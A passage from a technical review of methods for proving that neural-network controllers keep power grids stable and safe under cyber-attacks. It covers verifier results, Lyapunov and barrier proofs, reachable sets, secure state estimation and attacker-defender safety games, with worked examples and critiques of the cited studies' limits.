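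The 18-second proof, however, applies to generator limits set 20 per cent above their real values. At the real limits, and even at 10 per cent above them, the verifier found violations. The experiment tested speed, so the violations do not count against the method. But quoting the time without the limits would make the network look safer than it was.

### What a proven label is worth

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis start from one operating point and let every input move by up to a chosen distance ε. The optimiser then minimises

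score for "safe" − score for "unsafe".

If the minimum is above zero, the network labels every state in that region "safe". They can also find the largest region in which the label stays the same. An operator could then learn, for example, that the network labels every state "safe" when one generator produces 50 to 100 MW and another produces 30 to 80 MW.

The label can still be wrong in part of the region. On the 9-junction grid, the region around zero load and generation that the pruned network was proven to label "safe" extended slightly beyond the truly safe one, so the proof was correct but covered some unsafe states. Certifying the controller therefore requires comparing the network's labels with the grid's own equations, as well as a proof about the network.

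This comparison is needed even when the network is highly accurate. On a 14-junction grid, the network was right in 99.8 per cent of test cases, but a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 99.0 per cent because nearly all the cases were unsafe. The optimiser found a safe case that the network mislabelled as unsafe after the inputs changed by just 0.5 per cent. That error would only raise a false alarm, but labelling an unsafe case as safe could hide a dangerous state.

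Such counterexamples are also useful for training. After Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 of them to the training data for the 9-junction grid, accuracy on new cases rose from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent.

The input set has to be physically realistic too. When the optimiser searched for the most wind power that the network would classify as safe, it returned 97 to 99 per cent of the wind farm's capacity, while the true maximum was 92.5 per cent. It had found cases with no load to use the wind power and no other generation. After the researchers added the rule that supply must match demand, the results fell to 89 and 90 per cent. Such rules need care in a certificate against attacks, because false readings need not obey the laws of physics, and a rule that excludes impossible states could also exclude an attack.

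Line flows are harder to verify than generator limits because they depend on the grid's equations as well as the neural network's outputs. Chevalier and colleagues found a way to include linear versions of those equations and tested it on a grid with four junctions and a neural network with only four ReLUs. An exact optimiser showed that the neural network was safe in all six tests, but the faster bounds, computed without any splitting, proved it safe in only two. The researchers had not yet built the method into the branch-and-bound software, so its speed on a real grid was unknown.

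### Proofs about a stand-in for the grid

A detailed simulation of a fault can take from several to tens of seconds, so Su and Zhao trained networks to predict its result in less than a hundredth of a second. The prediction is a stability index,

100 × (360° − δ) ÷ (360° + δ),

where δ is the largest angle that opens up between any two generators during the disturbance. A negative index means that a generator has fallen a full turn out of step.

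The study used 1,000 random operating points and let generation and demand vary by 5 per cent around each. Its procedure starts with the check that needs the least computation.

1. Search for an input that changes the network's label, by moving in the direction that changes its output fastest. This took about 0.008 seconds and succeeded for 63.4 per cent of the points.
2. Try to prove with linear bounds that the label cannot change. This settled another 29.7 per cent.
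3. Split the remaining cases with branch and bound, which proved 6.5 per cent and left 0.4 per cent undecided.

The search in the first step can find failures but cannot prove anything, so the proofs must come from the other two steps, which cannot find failures. Running the search first saves time because it removes most fragile cases before they reach the slow methods.

Su and Zhao then used the verifier to choose generator settings. They started with the cheapest schedule that the network classified as stable and allowed larger variations of 20 per cent in renewable output, 8 per cent in other generation and 10 per cent in demand. They ran hundreds of simulations at random points in this range, and the generators fell out of step in two. They raised the required stability index until the verifier could prove that the network would classify every point in the range as stable. The final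 schedule moved about 26 MW from one generator to another and raised the cost from $19,035.60 to $19,057.80. Further simulations at random points found no instability.

This improvement takes little effort, but the proof covers only the network, not the simulation it replaces. The verified network had mislabelled 0.85 per cent of test cases, so an unstable point could lie inside the proven range and be labelled "stable". Ruling that out would require a bound on the difference between the network and the simulation over the whole range, which random simulations cannot provide. The method also sets up the grid before a disturbance, so it complements an attack responder rather than replacing one.

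### Scaling in 2025 and 2026

Power flow on a real grid follows nonlinear equations, which make verification much harder. Chevalier and colleagues cite earlier work in which exact checks of this kind took up to five hours on small grids. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, from the same Danish research group, extends verification of the nonlinear limits to grids with 57 to 793 junctions. The neural networks have three hidden layers with 75 to 250 units each.

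The researchers compare two designs. One network predicts only the generators' settings. A separate program then calculates the voltages and line flows by repeated approximation, which the verifier cannot analyse. The other network predicts the voltage at every junction, so the remaining quantities can be calculated with formulas that the verifier can bound. The second design allows a more complete check, but its predictions do not balance power exactly at every junction. The researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1 per cent across the whole grid.

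The training score also includes the verifier's bounds, so training reduces the worst possible violation and not just the violations in the training examples. After training, the software uses a binary search to find an upper limit on each violation. It checks whether the violation can exceed some value, then raises or lowers that value and checks again. If a check takes too long, the software keeps the last limit it proved, which is still valid but may be loose.

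For the networks that predict generator settings, this training reduced the worst violations of generator output limits by at least 55 per cent. The worst violation of generator voltage limits fell to 10 per cent of nominal voltage or less, which is still large because a normal voltage band extends only 5 per cent either side of nominal. The researchers say they verified all operating limits, meaning that they proved how badly the networks could violate each limit, not that the networks obey them. The proofs also assume demand between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal, so they would not cover an attack that pushed demand higher.

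*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal verification only for small grids, because the computation required grows too quickly with grid size. For medium-sized grids, it relies on tests and argues that the guarantee "can be almost assured" if enough small and medium grids pass. That may be a reasonable engineering judgement, but it is weaker than a proof, especially against an attacker who looks for exceptions.

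Verifiers can contain errors. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tests them on cases already known to be robust. A verifier that reports a counterexample in such a case must be wrong. Rounding can also cause errors, because a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the rounded numbers a computer uses. A certificate should name the verifier and its version, and ideally a second verifier should repeat the check.

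### A protection agent trained on five attacks

Maiti and Dey applied a verifier to an attack responder. Their neural network takes as inputs the frequency and output of each generator, the flows on the lines, the state of the breakers, and a signal from a detector at each generator. Each detector compares its generator's measured output with the prediction of a model with 19 state variables. The responder acts when the grid becomes unsafe or a detector raises an alarm.

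Each of the three grid models had its own responder, trained on 500 simulated episodes of about nine minutes each, or 75 hours per grid. The training included five attack types. The table describes these attacks and the tests on the 14-junction grid.

| Attack | Effect on the grid | Size in the test | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black IoT | Many heavy appliances switch on and off together | Results omitted as similar to MaD IoT | Not given |
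| MaD IoT | The same, at the junctions with the least stable voltage | 30% of load | Trips 10% of generation and sheds 5% of load |
| False data injection | False readings upset the balance of supply and demand | 40% of flow readings | Not given |
| Scaling | False readings exaggerate the flows between areas | All readings between areas | Sheds 30% of load at 0.3 seconds and again at 0.6 seconds |
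| Breaker takeover | Loads, generators and lines disconnect | 50% of breakers | Sheds 25% of load at 0.4 and 0.7 seconds, trips 5% of generation at 1.7 seconds |

In these tests, the responder kept average frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, while conventional protection did not. On the 39-junction grid, Maiti and Dey also compared the responder with two earlier defences, each of which worked only against the attack it was designed for. When five lines failed and four transformers short-circuited without an attack, the responder did about as well as conventional protection. When the grid model contained large errors in the properties of its lines, frequency deviated by between 0.5 and 2 Hz.

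The frequency results do not show how much supply customers lost. If each cut in the scaling test removed 30 per cent of the original load, customers lost 60 per cent of their supply within 0.6 seconds. The paper gives neither the unserved energy nor the time until reconnection, so the responder might fail a requirement like the example claim's limit of 20 MWh. Maiti and Dey also do not explain why disconnecting load helped. The scaling attack drove frequency up under conventional protection, and disconnecting load normally raises it further.

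In the hardware-in-the-loop tests, the trained neural network ran on a laptop and exchanged readings and commands with the simulated grid over a direct Ethernet connection. The set-up included no physical relays or breakers, and a direct connection does not reproduce the delays and lost messages of a utility's communication network.

### The check that failed and the check that passed

Maiti and Dey verified the trained network with star sets in NNV, a public toolbox. The verification took 20 minutes, but they do not state how many units the network has, so readers can infer little from that time about how the method would scale.

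The researchers trained the neural network to keep the frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, but the verifier could find counterexamples to that requirement. They then defined "unsafe" as below 58 Hz or above 62 Hz, and the verifier found none. They justify the wider band by saying that the attackers mainly aim to damage customers' equipment, and they expect such damage only outside those limits.

A band of 58 to 62 Hz may be a sensible limit for preventing damage, but staying within it does not guarantee supply. In the protection scheme that Maiti and Dey use, all generation trips at once at 61.8 Hz, and by the time frequency falls to 58.3 Hz, relays have signalled for 45 per cent of load to be disconnected. The responder passed the check for this band, but the grid could still black out without leaving it.

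A more basic problem is that the check compares actions with frequencies. The network's outputs are actions, such as opening a breaker or reducing a generator's output, but the published algorithm calculates the set of possible outputs and looks for any overlap with a set of unsafe frequencies. An output of 0.15 might mean "trip 15 per cent of generation", and it makes no sense to ask whether that number lies between 58 and 62 Hz. The algorithm lacks a necessary step that converts actions into frequencies. The software may have included one, but Maiti and Dey do not describe it.

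The input set allows frequencies up to 80 Hz, to represent the worst attacks. If the grid can start at 80 Hz, no controller can keep it between 58 and 62 Hz from the beginning. A controller could at most bring the frequency back within a stated time, which is a different requirement. The paper gives no ranges for the other inputs. As printed, the algorithm also returns "safe" as soon as one branch passes, even if others have not been checked, although the toolbox may well check them all. The published check therefore does not establish that the responder prevents damage "under all attack scenarios".

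### From actions to frequencies

A claim about the grid needs the grid's equations and the attack set as well as the network. The inertia formula gives a simple example. With an inertia constant H of 4 seconds, frequency changes at

7.5 × (surplus − share of generation tripped) Hz per second,

where the surplus is also a share of rated power. Suppose an attack creates a surplus of 10 per cent, and a verifier proves that the network will trip between 8 and 15 per cent of generation for every reading in the input set. Frequency then changes by between −0.375 and +0.15 Hz per second. If it starts at 60 Hz, it stays between 59.625 and 60.15 Hz for the first second, as long as nothing else changes.

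If the attacker can instead create any surplus from 5 to 15 per cent, the same bounds on the network's output allow a frequency anywhere from 59.25 to 60.525 Hz after one second, which breaks the 59.5 to 60.5 Hz requirement at both ends. The network may still be safe, because it may trip less generation when the surplus is small. But separate ranges for the surplus and the action don't capture how the action depends on the surplus, just as interval arithmetic didn't capture how the two terms were related in the first example.

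A verifier has to analyze the network and the grid together, as a closed loop. It starts with a set of possible grid states, accounts for every change the attacker can make to the readings, and bounds the actions the network could take. It then uses the grid's equations to find the set of states that could follow, and repeats the process. Every state the grid could reach must meet the requirement, including those between the network's decisions. The model should also include breaker delays and the action of the fixed relays.

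Any looseness in the bounds at one step enlarges the starting set for the next. Maiti and Dey trained their responder with a time step of 0.01 seconds, so one hour contains 360,000 steps. Following every step for that long would probably make the bounds too loose to be useful, so claims about longer periods usually need a proof of stability over time.

Maiti and Dey trained the responder on one attack at a time, and they warn that it may do worse against several simultaneous attacks or against new ones. They plan to train it on combinations of attacks. That could improve its responses, but a certificate would cover those combinations only if the verifier's attack set also included them.

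## Proving that the grid and its controller stay stable together

Checking a controller's orders one at a time can miss an instability that builds up over many steps. Suppose a solar inverter corrects the local voltage once a second, and the voltage is 1 per cent too high. The inverter absorbs reactive power, which is the right response and well within its limits, but the correction is 2.2 times as large as the error, so the voltage ends up 1.2 per cent too low. The next correction leaves it 1.44 per cent too high, and after nine corrections it is off by more than 5 per cent, outside the normal band. A verifier that checked only the direction and limits of each order would approve all nine.

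Training can miss the same problem. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, trained neural networks to steady frequency on a 39-junction model of the New England grid. When they left the networks' structure unrestricted, the training score levelled off as it should, but the trained controller made the grid oscillate widely. Each training run lasted only two seconds (200 steps of 0.01 seconds), and no finite number of such runs can cover every starting state and all later times.

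### Lyapunov functions, barriers and reachable sets

The equation dx/dt = F(x) describes the grid and its controller together, where x lists the frequencies, angles and other state variables, and x = 0 is the normal operating point.

A Lyapunov function V works like the height of a ball in a bowl with friction. It must satisfy

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and dV/dt < 0 for every other x.

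If these conditions hold in some region, the system returns to normal from any state in a bounded set {V ≤ c} that fits inside the region. V keeps falling, so the state can't leave that set. Proving this doesn't require simulating the 360,000 steps in an hour of operation.

Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, show that a solver can accept an unstable system if it checks only that V falls. Their example doubles its state at every step, so it is unstable. Yet the function V(x) = (x² − 4)² ÷ 5 is never negative, and it falls from 3.10 at x = 0.25 to 2.81 at x = 0.5. V has a peak at zero instead of a low point, so near zero a falling V means the state is moving away from zero.

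A barrier function B marks a boundary that the system must not cross. B is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the proof shows that

dB/dt > 0 wherever B = 0.

A barrier turns the state back at the boundary but doesn't require the system to settle. This is useful during attacks, because an attacker may never stop disturbing the grid.

Reachable sets answer the question more directly. A forward reachable set contains every state the system could get to. A backward reachable set contains every starting state from which the worst attack could cause a failure within a time T. To find it, let l(x) be the distance from failure, for example 0.5 Hz minus the size of the frequency deviation, and compute

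m(x) = smallest value of l over all attacks and all times up to T.

Starting states with m(x) above zero are safe for that long.

### One area under two attacks

A single area with one frequency is simple enough to prove by hand. Let f be the deviation from 60 Hz, and suppose that

M df/dt = −D f + u + w.

M is the grid's inertia, and D is the damping that demand and governors provide by responding to frequency. The attacker switches appliances to create a power surplus or shortage w of at most W. The controller orders battery power u = −k(f + e), where the gain k sets how strongly it responds and e is a false shift of at most E in the frequency reading.

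The example grid has 1,000 MW of demand, and we measure power in units of 100 MW. D = 1 means 100 MW of help per hertz, W = 0.5 means an attack of 50 MW, and k = 9 means the battery responds with 900 MW per hertz, up to its rated power.

Take V = ½Mf² as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −(D + k)f² + f(w − ke) ≤ −|f| × [(D + k)|f| − (W + kE)].

The bracket is positive whenever |f| is larger than (W + kE) ÷ (D + k), so a larger deviation always shrinks towards that value. The final bound is therefore

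|f| ≤ (W + kE) ÷ (D + k).

If the deviation starts inside the bound, it stays inside. The bound is tight, because an attacker who holds w = W and e = −E pushes the deviation up to it. The table gives the bound in hertz for W = 0.5 and D = 1.

| False shift in readings (E) | No control | k = 9 | k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 Hz | 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 Hz | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 Hz | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

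The bound is a weighted average of W/D and E, with weights D and k. W/D is the deviation without any control. Raising k moves the bound towards E, so a stronger response helps only when E is below W/D. When E is above W/D, the bound is higher with the controller than without it. With k = 9 and E = 1, an attacker who switches no appliances can still move the frequency by 0.9 Hz, because the controller unbalances the grid in response to the false reading.

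Engineers who tune a controller for faults tend to choose a high gain k, because ordinary meter errors are small. When they tune it for attacks, they need to derive a limit on the meter error E from the attack set before they can choose k.

### A neural network in place of the fixed gain

A neural controller has no single k, but the same proof works if its gain stays between two limits. Let the network order u = −φ(z) for a reading z = f + e. A verifier of the kind described for single networks could prove that

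4z ≤ φ(z) ≤ 9z for every z from 0 to 0.5,

and the mirror image for negative readings. At each moment, the network then acts like a fixed controller with some gain between 4 and 9. The gain may change from one moment to the next, but V = ½Mf² works for all of them, so the bound is the worst one in the range. With E = 0.02, that is 0.116 Hz, from the weakest gain of 4. With E = 1, the strongest gain would be the worst, but a false shift that large would take readings outside the range that the verifier checked.

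Most attack responders have more than one input. If false readings on the other inputs can change the order by at most R, the engineer can add R to W, which raises the bound to (W + R + kE) ÷ (D + k).

The verified range ends at 0.5 Hz because the example grid's batteries can deliver at most 200 MW, or 2 units. A gain of 4 uses all of that power at 0.5 Hz, so no network could meet the lower limit beyond 0.5 Hz.

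Battery power also limits what any controller can do. If the battery can supply or absorb at most U, a lasting attack of size W leaves a frequency deviation of at least (W − U) ÷ D. With 200 MW of battery power, an attack of 300 MW causes a deviation of at least 1 Hz, however well the controller was trained. The controller can keep the deviation within 0.5 Hz only if the attack is no larger than 250 MW, unless it can also disconnect customers or generators.

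The battery's stored energy also limits how long the controller can contain the frequency deviation. If the attacker keeps 50 MW of appliances switched on and the readings are true, the controller with k = 9 discharges the battery at 45 MW. A 200 MWh battery lasts about four and a half hours at that rate, and then the deviation grows to 0.5 Hz unless slower generators have taken over.

If a system is unstable without control, a limit on how strongly the controller can act can make recovery impossible. In one example that Detailleur and colleagues use, a quantity grows by 5 per cent per step, and the controller can change it by at most 0.1 per step. Once the quantity reaches 2, even the strongest correction only holds it there (1.05 × 2 − 0.1 = 2). A certificate can therefore cover only starting states below 2.

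### How solvers find and check a proof

For larger systems, a program has to search for V. One approach uses the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. For example,

x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y²,

so the left side is never below zero. Sum-of-squares solvers look for a polynomial V such that both V and its rate of decrease can be written this way. Neural networks built from the function y = max(z, 0) fit in exactly, because three polynomial conditions describe it:

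y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y(y − z) = 0.

Detailleur and colleagues used this method on a controller with two hidden layers of five units each, trained to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. They proved that the system returns to normal from a region of starting states, including some for which the slower controller's problem has no solution. But their examples have only two state variables. They also point out that deciding stability is NP-hard even for a network with a single neuron, so no known method is fast in every case. A failed search for V doesn't prove the system unstable, because a proof of stability may need a more complicated V than the solver tried.

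In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train the controller and V together, each as a network with 80 hidden units.

1. Train both networks on random states, with a penalty wherever V fails to be positive or fails to fall.
2. Search for states that break the conditions, add them to the training data and train again. Repeat until the search finds none.
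3. Give the conditions to dReal, a solver that divides the region into boxes and bounds the conditions over each box with interval arithmetic. If a box fails, the solver splits it. If a very small box still fails, take new training states from it and return to step 1.
4. Treat a small ball around the normal operating point separately. V and its rate of change both approach zero there, so interval bounds cannot settle their signs. Inside the ball, use a linear approximation and a bound on how sharply the true system curves away from it.

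This is called counterexample-guided training. The search in step 2 only saves time, and the proof comes from steps 3 and 4.

Step 4 has a gap because Hu and colleagues take the bound on curvature from the highest value at densely sampled points, and the true maximum could be higher. In their magnetic levitation example, the argument needs the small ball's radius to be below 0.0617, and they use 0.04. The argument would fail if the true curvature were about 1.5 times the highest sampled value. In their other example, it would fail at eight times the highest sampled value. Interval arithmetic could probably supply a proven bound in both cases, but the published certificates are not complete proofs. Both examples have three state variables, and neither is a power grid.

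### Controllers that are stable by construction

Instead of checking a network after training, a designer can choose a structure that rules out instability. Cui and colleagues did this for batteries and other inverter-connected equipment, using the standard equations for a grid with several generators. At junction i,

Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where ωᵢ is the frequency deviation, pᵢ the net power going in and uᵢ the power that the controller takes out. The last term is the power flowing to other junctions, which depends on the angles θ and the strength B of each line.

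Cui and colleagues prove that the frequency settles if each controller's output uᵢ always rises with its local frequency deviation ωᵢ. They also set uᵢ to zero at zero deviation, so that the controller doesn't act when nothing is wrong. Their Lyapunov function V adds the energy of the frequency deviations to the energy stored in the angles, plus a small cross term. Because uᵢ rises with ωᵢ, the controller takes more power out of the parts of the grid that run fast and less out of those that run slow. This drains the energy, so V falls. The result doesn't depend on the inertia, the strength of the lines or the number of junctions.

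A network can have this property whatever its training does. For positive deviations, the function

u(ω) = 4 max(ω, 0) + 5 max(ω − 0.1, 0)

has a slope of 4 up to 0.1 Hz and 9 beyond it. Training may change the slopes and the point where they switch, but the design prevents any slope from becoming negative. The restriction costs little, because with enough units such a network can come close to any smooth rising function. In simulations, the restricted network outperformed both the best linear controller and the unrestricted network.

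The proof covers fewer starting states than Cui and colleagues claim. They state that the grid recovers from any state in which the angles between connected junctions are below 90 degrees. But if an angle starts at 89 degrees and is still widening, the state leaves that region at once, and the proof no longer applies. As with any Lyapunov function V, the argument supports recovery only from a set {V ≤ c} that fits inside the region.

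A certificate against attacks must also show more than stability. If an attacker adds lasting demand, the frequency settles at a new value, which could lie outside the permitted band. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who keeps switching appliances on and off or falsifies the local reading, so a designer would still need a bound like the one for a single area. The structure does help against false readings from elsewhere, because each controller uses only its local frequency reading.

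Voltage control needs an upper limit on the slope too. In the inverter example at the start, let X be the change in voltage per unit of reactive power and g the slope of the controller. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − Xg, so the voltage settles only if Xg is between 0 and 2. In the example, Xg was 2.2. A neural controller whose slopes all stay between 0 and 2/X, with a margin at both ends, would be stable by construction at that junction. But X depends on the grid, and an attacker who opens a breaker may raise it, so the certificate has to use the highest X that the attack set allows. With many inverters, the limit must also account for their effects on one another.

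### Verification with uncertain readings

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the error in a controller's readings takes the worst possible value, within a limit, at every moment. They compute the backward reachable set of the closed loop under that assumption. Their examples are an aircraft and a rover, but a grid with false readings poses the same problem.

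The aircraft steers along a runway using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. It fails if it strays 10 metres from the centre line. The controller was safe when the error limit covered 99.68 per cent of the errors on test images, but unsafe when the limit covered 99.7 per cent. With some other gain settings, it stayed safe at the higher limit. With a setting that responded strongly to sideways position, the controller overcorrected when the estimate was wrong and steered the aircraft off the runway. A high k does similar harm in the single area.

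A certificate against attacks would need a limit derived from the attack set, since covering 99.7 per cent of test errors would not be enough.

In the rover example, Lin and colleagues tested a conventional controller by running 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the reachability method found. For a neural controller, the researchers first used a network verifier to bound the steering commands, then computed the reachable set from those bounds. This overstates the danger but doesn't miss any unsafe states.

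They also compared their method with NNV, the toolbox Maiti and Dey used for their attack responder. NNV follows sets of states forward step by step, and its errors add up. After half a second, the region NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs, and after 2.5 seconds it was 3.2 times as large.

The method stores values on a lattice, with about 100 points for each variable. Three state variables require a million points. The New England model, with ten generator frequencies and nine angle differences, would require 10³⁸. Values between lattice points are only approximate, so a strict proof would also have to bound their error.

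Barrier functions avoid the lattice. They can allow for uncertain readings if the condition at the boundary holds for every possible error. In the single area, keeping the frequency within 0.1 Hz with k = 9 requires

(D + k) × 0.1 > W + kE,

so E must be below 0.056 Hz. Lin and colleagues note that when the error limit is too large, a barrier of this kind may not exist.

### When the true state cannot be recovered

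The bound E can be small only if the controller can work out the true state despite false readings. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) gives a standard version of the problem. The attacker can replace the readings of at most s sensors with any values. The defender doesn't know which sensors are attacked, but the set stays the same over time.

Suppose five meters measure the same frequency. If two give false readings, the other three still agree, and the controller can use their value. If three give the same false reading, the controller cannot determine which group is right. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives the same limit for one estimator, which works only while the attacker controls fewer than half of the measurements.

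Most readings on a grid have fewer duplicates than this. In general, if an attacker can falsify s sensors and the readings have no noise, the defender can recover the state only if the readings would still determine it after any 2s sensors were removed. Otherwise, two different states could produce the same readings, each with its own set of s false sensors.

The junction with three meters fails this test even with one false sensor. If the meters read 130 and 50 MW on the two lines and 151 MW for the total, the readings don't add up. The first line could be carrying 101 MW, the second could be carrying 21 MW, or the total could be 180 MW, so the error check raises an alarm but doesn't show the responder which reading to ignore. As the stealthy attacks on state estimation showed, two matching false readings would not even raise the alarm.

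Readings over time provide extra information, because the grid's equations link each state to the next. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) analyses how many attacks a linear system can withstand when its state is estimated from such readings, and how changes to the system could raise that number. It also presents an efficient method for estimating the state, which is needed because trying every possible set of false sensors soon becomes impractical. The 300-junction test grid has 1,122 meters, from which more than 10²³ different sets of ten can be chosen.

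Fawzi and colleagues also proved that designing a controller that withstands such attacks reduces to designing an estimator that withstands them. This helps certification because engineers can treat the estimator and the controller as separate problems. But the result is for linear systems, and it helps only while the number of false sensors is below the limit. Above that limit, the attacker can hold the estimate far from the truth, and a high gain makes the outcome worse.

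Sensors that share a communication link should count as a group, like batteries that share a control platform. A correct state estimate also doesn't ensure that equipment follows commands, as noted in the survey. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) derives exact conditions for recovering the state when the attacker also controls some of the equipment. Even when these conditions hold, the controller must stabilize the grid with the equipment it still controls.

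### Neural energy functions for larger grids

A Lyapunov function V for one grid usually stops being valid when a line opens. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* tries to avoid this by learning a V that works for a whole class of grids. It uses nine small neural networks, one for each type of component or pair of components, such as generators, loads and lines. Each network estimates the energy of its component or pair, and V is the average of these estimates. To cover a larger grid, the software applies the same nine networks more times, without further training.

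The training set began with grids of 6 to 15 junctions and grids of 50 to 99. For the small grids, a solver proved that V falls over the whole range of states and settings, except that it may rise very slightly near the operating point. The proof therefore shows that the grid gets close to normal, not that it settles there exactly. For larger grids, the researchers relied on samples, including 100 million random ones for each of 100 grids with 200 junctions or more.

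By the 3/n rule, 100 million samples without a violation would put the share of bad states on a grid below about 3 in 100 million. That is strong evidence that random events are unlikely to put the grid in a bad state, but an attacker would look for one. The researchers also simulated 1,000 short circuits on each of four standard test grids, and V fell during recovery as it should. The grid recovered in every case, so the simulations did not test whether V would show that a grid is failing.

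The same paper learns stability conditions for microgrids, which are small networks that inverters can run on their own. Each junction has its own condition, and the microgrid counts as stable if all of them hold. The conditions cover only small disturbances, and all the checks were done on samples. Conditions learned on a 123-junction microgrid also passed on microgrids of 4 and 33 junctions. But when conditions learned on the 4-junction microgrid were applied to the 123-junction one, only 7 per cent of the settings they approved were stable.

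Removing a junction is the closest of these tests to an attack. On the 123-junction microgrid, the conditions were met in 40 of 42 such cases, but an attacker who can open breakers would choose one of the two where they were not. The conditions are also very cautious. Only about 16 per cent of the stable settings on that microgrid seem to meet them, compared with under 7 per cent for a condition derived by hand.

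### Model error, inverters and size

A proof applies only to the equations in it, so small omissions can matter. The bound for the single area assumes that the battery responds instantly, and it doesn't contain the inertia M. When the response is delayed, stability does depend on inertia. For the example grid, with H at 4 seconds and k = 9, a delay of more than about 0.25 seconds causes growing swings in frequency. With H at 2 seconds, the limit is about 0.125 seconds. Control-room readings that arrive every two to six seconds would be far too slow for this controller, even if it satisfies the bound.

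One remedy is to prove stability for a set of models. Hu and colleagues estimate their model from measurements and can require V to fall for every model that fits the data within a stated error. Their method requires a list of the terms that may appear in the equations and a limit on the error in the data. If an attacker had falsified the measurements, the set might not include an accurate model of the grid.

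Inverters add fast behaviour that the simplified equations leave out. The theorem that Cui and colleagues proved ignores losses on the lines and keeps all voltages fixed. They showed only by simulation that their controller stays stable with more detailed generators and with the circuits that inverters use to measure frequency. The energy function for large grids rests on similar simplifications. Neither the theorem nor the energy function could have ruled out the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, because it came from rising voltage. Protection relays also make a proof harder, since each one changes the equations when it acts.

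The table shows how far the proofs extend.

| Work | What it proves | What it only samples or simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Frequency settles on simplified grids of any size | Detailed generators and inverters on 39 junctions |
| Detailleur and colleagues | Stability of systems with two state variables, to the solver's numerical accuracy | Nothing essential |
| Hu and colleagues | V falls outside a small ball, with three state variables | The curvature bound inside the ball |
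| Lin and colleagues | Safety of an aircraft and a rover, up to lattice error | The size of the aircraft's camera errors |
| *A New Neural Network Paradigm*, energy function | V falls on small grids, within a tolerance | Grids of 50 junctions or more |
| *A New Neural Network Paradigm*, microgrids | Nothing | Stability on 4, 33 and 123 junctions |

The only proof that covers large grids relies on a simple structure and simple equations. The numerical methods can handle more complicated controllers, but the computation they require grows too quickly with the number of variables.

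Engineers could divide a grid into areas and prove a bound for each one, treating power from its neighbours as part of the disturbance. If the flow from a neighbour can vary by 30 MW, the single area's W rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and with E = 0.02 its bound grows from 0.068 to 0.098 Hz. The engineers would then have to prove that the flow varies by no more than 30 MW when every area is at its bound. If it varies more, they must assume a larger variation and repeat the calculation, and the bounds may become too wide to be useful.

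## Shields, backup controllers and whether any defence exists

When a stability proof fails, engineers may not know whether the controller is at fault or the task is impossible. Retraining could help only if some other controller could keep the grid stable under the attack set. The N-k search settles that question for one attack followed by one response. A controller that responds to cyber-attacks faces a longer exchange, because the attacker can watch each response and then act again.

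### Safety games

Computer scientists model the exchange between attacker and defender as a safety game. Each position records the state of the system and whose turn it is, and each move leads to another position. Some positions are unsafe, such as those in which customers have no power. The defender wins if play never reaches an unsafe position, however long it continues.

Suppose a single line supplies a town, and an attacker can open the line's breaker. A full battery can supply the town until the controller closes the breaker again. On each of its turns, the controller closes the breaker if it is open, then either fills the battery or sells the stored energy and leaves the battery empty. The game has six positions.

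| Position | Whose turn | Line | Battery | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | attacker | connected | full | On battery, Charged |
| Exposed | attacker | connected | empty | Blackout, Drained |
| On battery | controller | disconnected | supplying the town | Ready, Exposed |
| Charged | controller | connected | full | Ready, Exposed |
| Drained | controller | connected | empty | Ready, Exposed |
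| Blackout | none | disconnected | empty | none |

To find where the attacker can force a blackout, we work backwards.

1. Mark every unsafe position.
2. Mark any attacker position with at least one move to a marked position, because the attacker needs only one.
3. Mark any controller position whose moves all lead to marked positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they mark nothing new.

In the example, step 1 marks Blackout. Step 2 marks Exposed, because opening the breaker while the battery is empty cuts off the town. The calculation then stops, because the controller can always return to Ready, and neither of the attacker's moves from Ready leads to a marked position. The four unmarked positions form the winning region, and from any of them the controller can keep the town supplied indefinitely.

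Suppose a stronger attacker can also hold the breaker open until the battery is empty. Step 3 then marks On battery, because it leads only to Exposed. Step 2 marks Ready next, which leaves Charged and Drained with no safe move, and the winning region is empty. The attacker opens the breaker, waits for the battery to run down, and opens the breaker again as soon as the controller closes it. No controller could prevent this, however it was trained, so the operator would have to change the grid, for instance by building a second line.

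If this stronger attacker can open the breaker only once, Ready is a winning position again, provided the controller keeps the battery full until the attacker has opened the breaker. Each position must then also include whether the attacker has done so.

### Five networks with the same verdict

*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) applies this calculation to computer networks rather than grids. The network has five hosts: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. An intruder starts at the gateway, spreads along the links between hosts, and can make two attempts in total to take a host down. The defender can inspect, disconnect, reconnect or repair one host per turn. It must ensure that the database and the backup server are never both compromised or down, and that at least three hosts keep running.

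The game has 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 break the requirement outright. The backward calculation marks another 26,270 from which the attacker can force a violation. The starting position is among the remaining 23,730, so a defence exists. One side can always force a win in a finite game of this kind, so marking the starting position would have proved that no defence exists in the model.

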